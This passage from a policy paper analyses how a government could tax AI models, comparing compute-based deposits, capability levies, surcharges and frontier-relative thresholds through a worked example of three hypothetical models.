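The third row of the table shows what happens if the government can lower the charge but can't raise it. A's developer asks for a test and recovers its $300 million. The developers of B and C know that a test would show they owed more, so they don't ask. Revenue falls by three quarters, and the developers of the two dangerous models still pay only a quarter of what they should.

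A developer that knows its model's score will ask for a test only if:

capability levy + cost of the test < compute deposit

If the developer pays the $2.75 million for the test, testing a model with B's compute saves money only if the model scores below about 29. Testing a model with A's compute saves money even if it scores as high as 79. Voluntary refunds would therefore lower the charge on some very dangerous large models and leave most of the dangerous small ones undercharged.

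This still improves on the compute charge alone in one respect, because it no longer charges A for danger A doesn't have. The sum of squared errors, measured against the capability levy, falls by two thirds. But the remaining errors are all undercharges on dangerous models, which are the ones a corrective tax most needs to reach.

Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning. It let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many apparently decided that it didn't. A government running a deposit scheme therefore needs the power to order a test and raise the charge afterwards. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold is a partial equivalent, but it would not be enough for a tax, because models B and C are already above the threshold and would still be undercharged.

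The government could instead set every deposit at $400 million, the charge for the top score. All three developers would then want a test, since none could owe more after it. But together they would have to deposit $1.2 billion to cover final bills totaling $400 million, and small developers might not be able to borrow their share. Compulsory testing seems less costly.

Even with compulsory tests, B's and C's deposits would cover only a quarter of their final bills. C's developer should have to pay the balance before it publishes the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A's developer, by contrast, would be owed a refund. If it waits six months for the money and its cost of capital is 5% a year, the delay costs it $7.5 million. Paying interest on refunds would solve this, as it would for provisional bills. The government could also reduce the deposit if early test results were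 good, much as the EU accepts forecasts, and collect the difference later if those results proved wrong.

### How much compute should count after a test

A permanent compute charge makes sense only if compute still provides useful information once the assessor has tested the model. Suppose the government has a hazard score from a test and a prediction of that score from compute. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination is:

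combined score = w × test score + (1 − w) × score predicted from compute

w = (compute error)² ÷ ((compute error)² + (test error)²)

Each error here is a standard deviation. Suppose the prediction from compute has an error of 20 points:

| Test error | Weight on the test | Weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 94% | 6% |
| 10 points | 80% | 20% |
| 20 points | 50% | 50% |
| No test yet | 0% | 100% |

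The last row supports a deposit based on compute, since compute is the only information available before a test. After a test with the usual error of 5 points, compute should get very little weight. If B's compute predicted a score of 30 and its test gave 60, the combined score would be 58.2 and the levy would be $191 million, $9 million less than the levy on the test score alone.

The surcharge design raises half its revenue from compute, which would be about right if the test were no more accurate than the prediction from compute. That might be true of a new hazard with few good test tasks. Compute might also give some warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for. As tests improve, the government could lower the compute rate and rely more on the test score.

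The surcharge also has a notch at 50. B's developer would save nothing by lowering B's score from 60 to 50, but $100 million by lowering it to 49. The surcharge should therefore rise gradually with the score.

The next table compares the four main designs, using the earlier example of 100 models a year.

| | Compute charge only | Capability charge only | Deposit adjusted both ways | Compute charge plus surcharge |
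|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to risk | poor, since A pays most | good if the tests are good | good for tested models, poor for the rest | in between |
| Models tested | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Exposure to dispute | low, mostly about records | high, since the whole bill depends on the score | high, but for fewer models | moderate, mostly near tier boundaries |
| When developers pay | before or during training | after the test | deposit before training, balance after the test | compute part before training, surcharge after the test |
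| Revenue stability | high | low | early cash, but the government may have to refund it | moderate |

Stable revenue is not always desirable in a corrective tax. If the developers of B and C both lowered their models' scores to 50, the capability levy and the adjusted deposit would each raise $300 million instead of $400 million, because the models had become safer. The compute charge and the surcharge design would each still raise $400 million. A government that wants less danger should prefer the drop in revenue, unless it has already committed the money.

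The adjusted deposit looks like the best of the four if the assessor has reasonably accurate tests and the power to use them. If either is missing, a modest compute charge with a surcharge for clearly dangerous models would be a safer start.

### A base that moves with the frontier

The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class covers the most advanced models "at that point in time". The class may change as the technology improves and society adapts. This relative definition keeps the regulator's attention on a few leading developers. It also suits the tests, which compare models more reliably than they measure absolute danger.

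It would work badly as a tax base. Suppose the levy started 40 points below the highest hazard score of any current model:

frontier-relative levy = $5 million × (score − (highest score − 40))

When the highest score is 60, the levy starts at 20 and the developers of B and C owe $200 million each, as before. If B's score then rises to 70, the levy starts at 30. B's developer still owes $200 million, but C's bill falls to $150 million. The government collects $50 million less even though B has become more dangerous and C hasn't changed.

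The developer of the most dangerous model would always owe $200 million. Making the model more or less dangerous would not change that bill as long as the model still had the highest score. If every model's score rose by 20 points, every bill would stay the same, even if the new capabilities could cause far more harm.

A compute threshold that rose with frontier training compute would have a similar weakness. Suppose the assessor tested every model that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. The threshold would now be 3×10^25 FLOP, and B and C would be above it. According to Ansari's hardware paper, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. If that continued for a year, the threshold would rise to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and a new model with B's compute and B's dangerous capabilities would not be tested automatically.

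A threshold that moves with the frontier is more useful for deciding which models to test than for setting the tax. The assessor could test every model above a fixed compute line, along with smaller models whose general abilities come close to those of the leading model. It could then tax them all on a fixed hazard scale, so that the tax would rise as frontier models became more dangerous.
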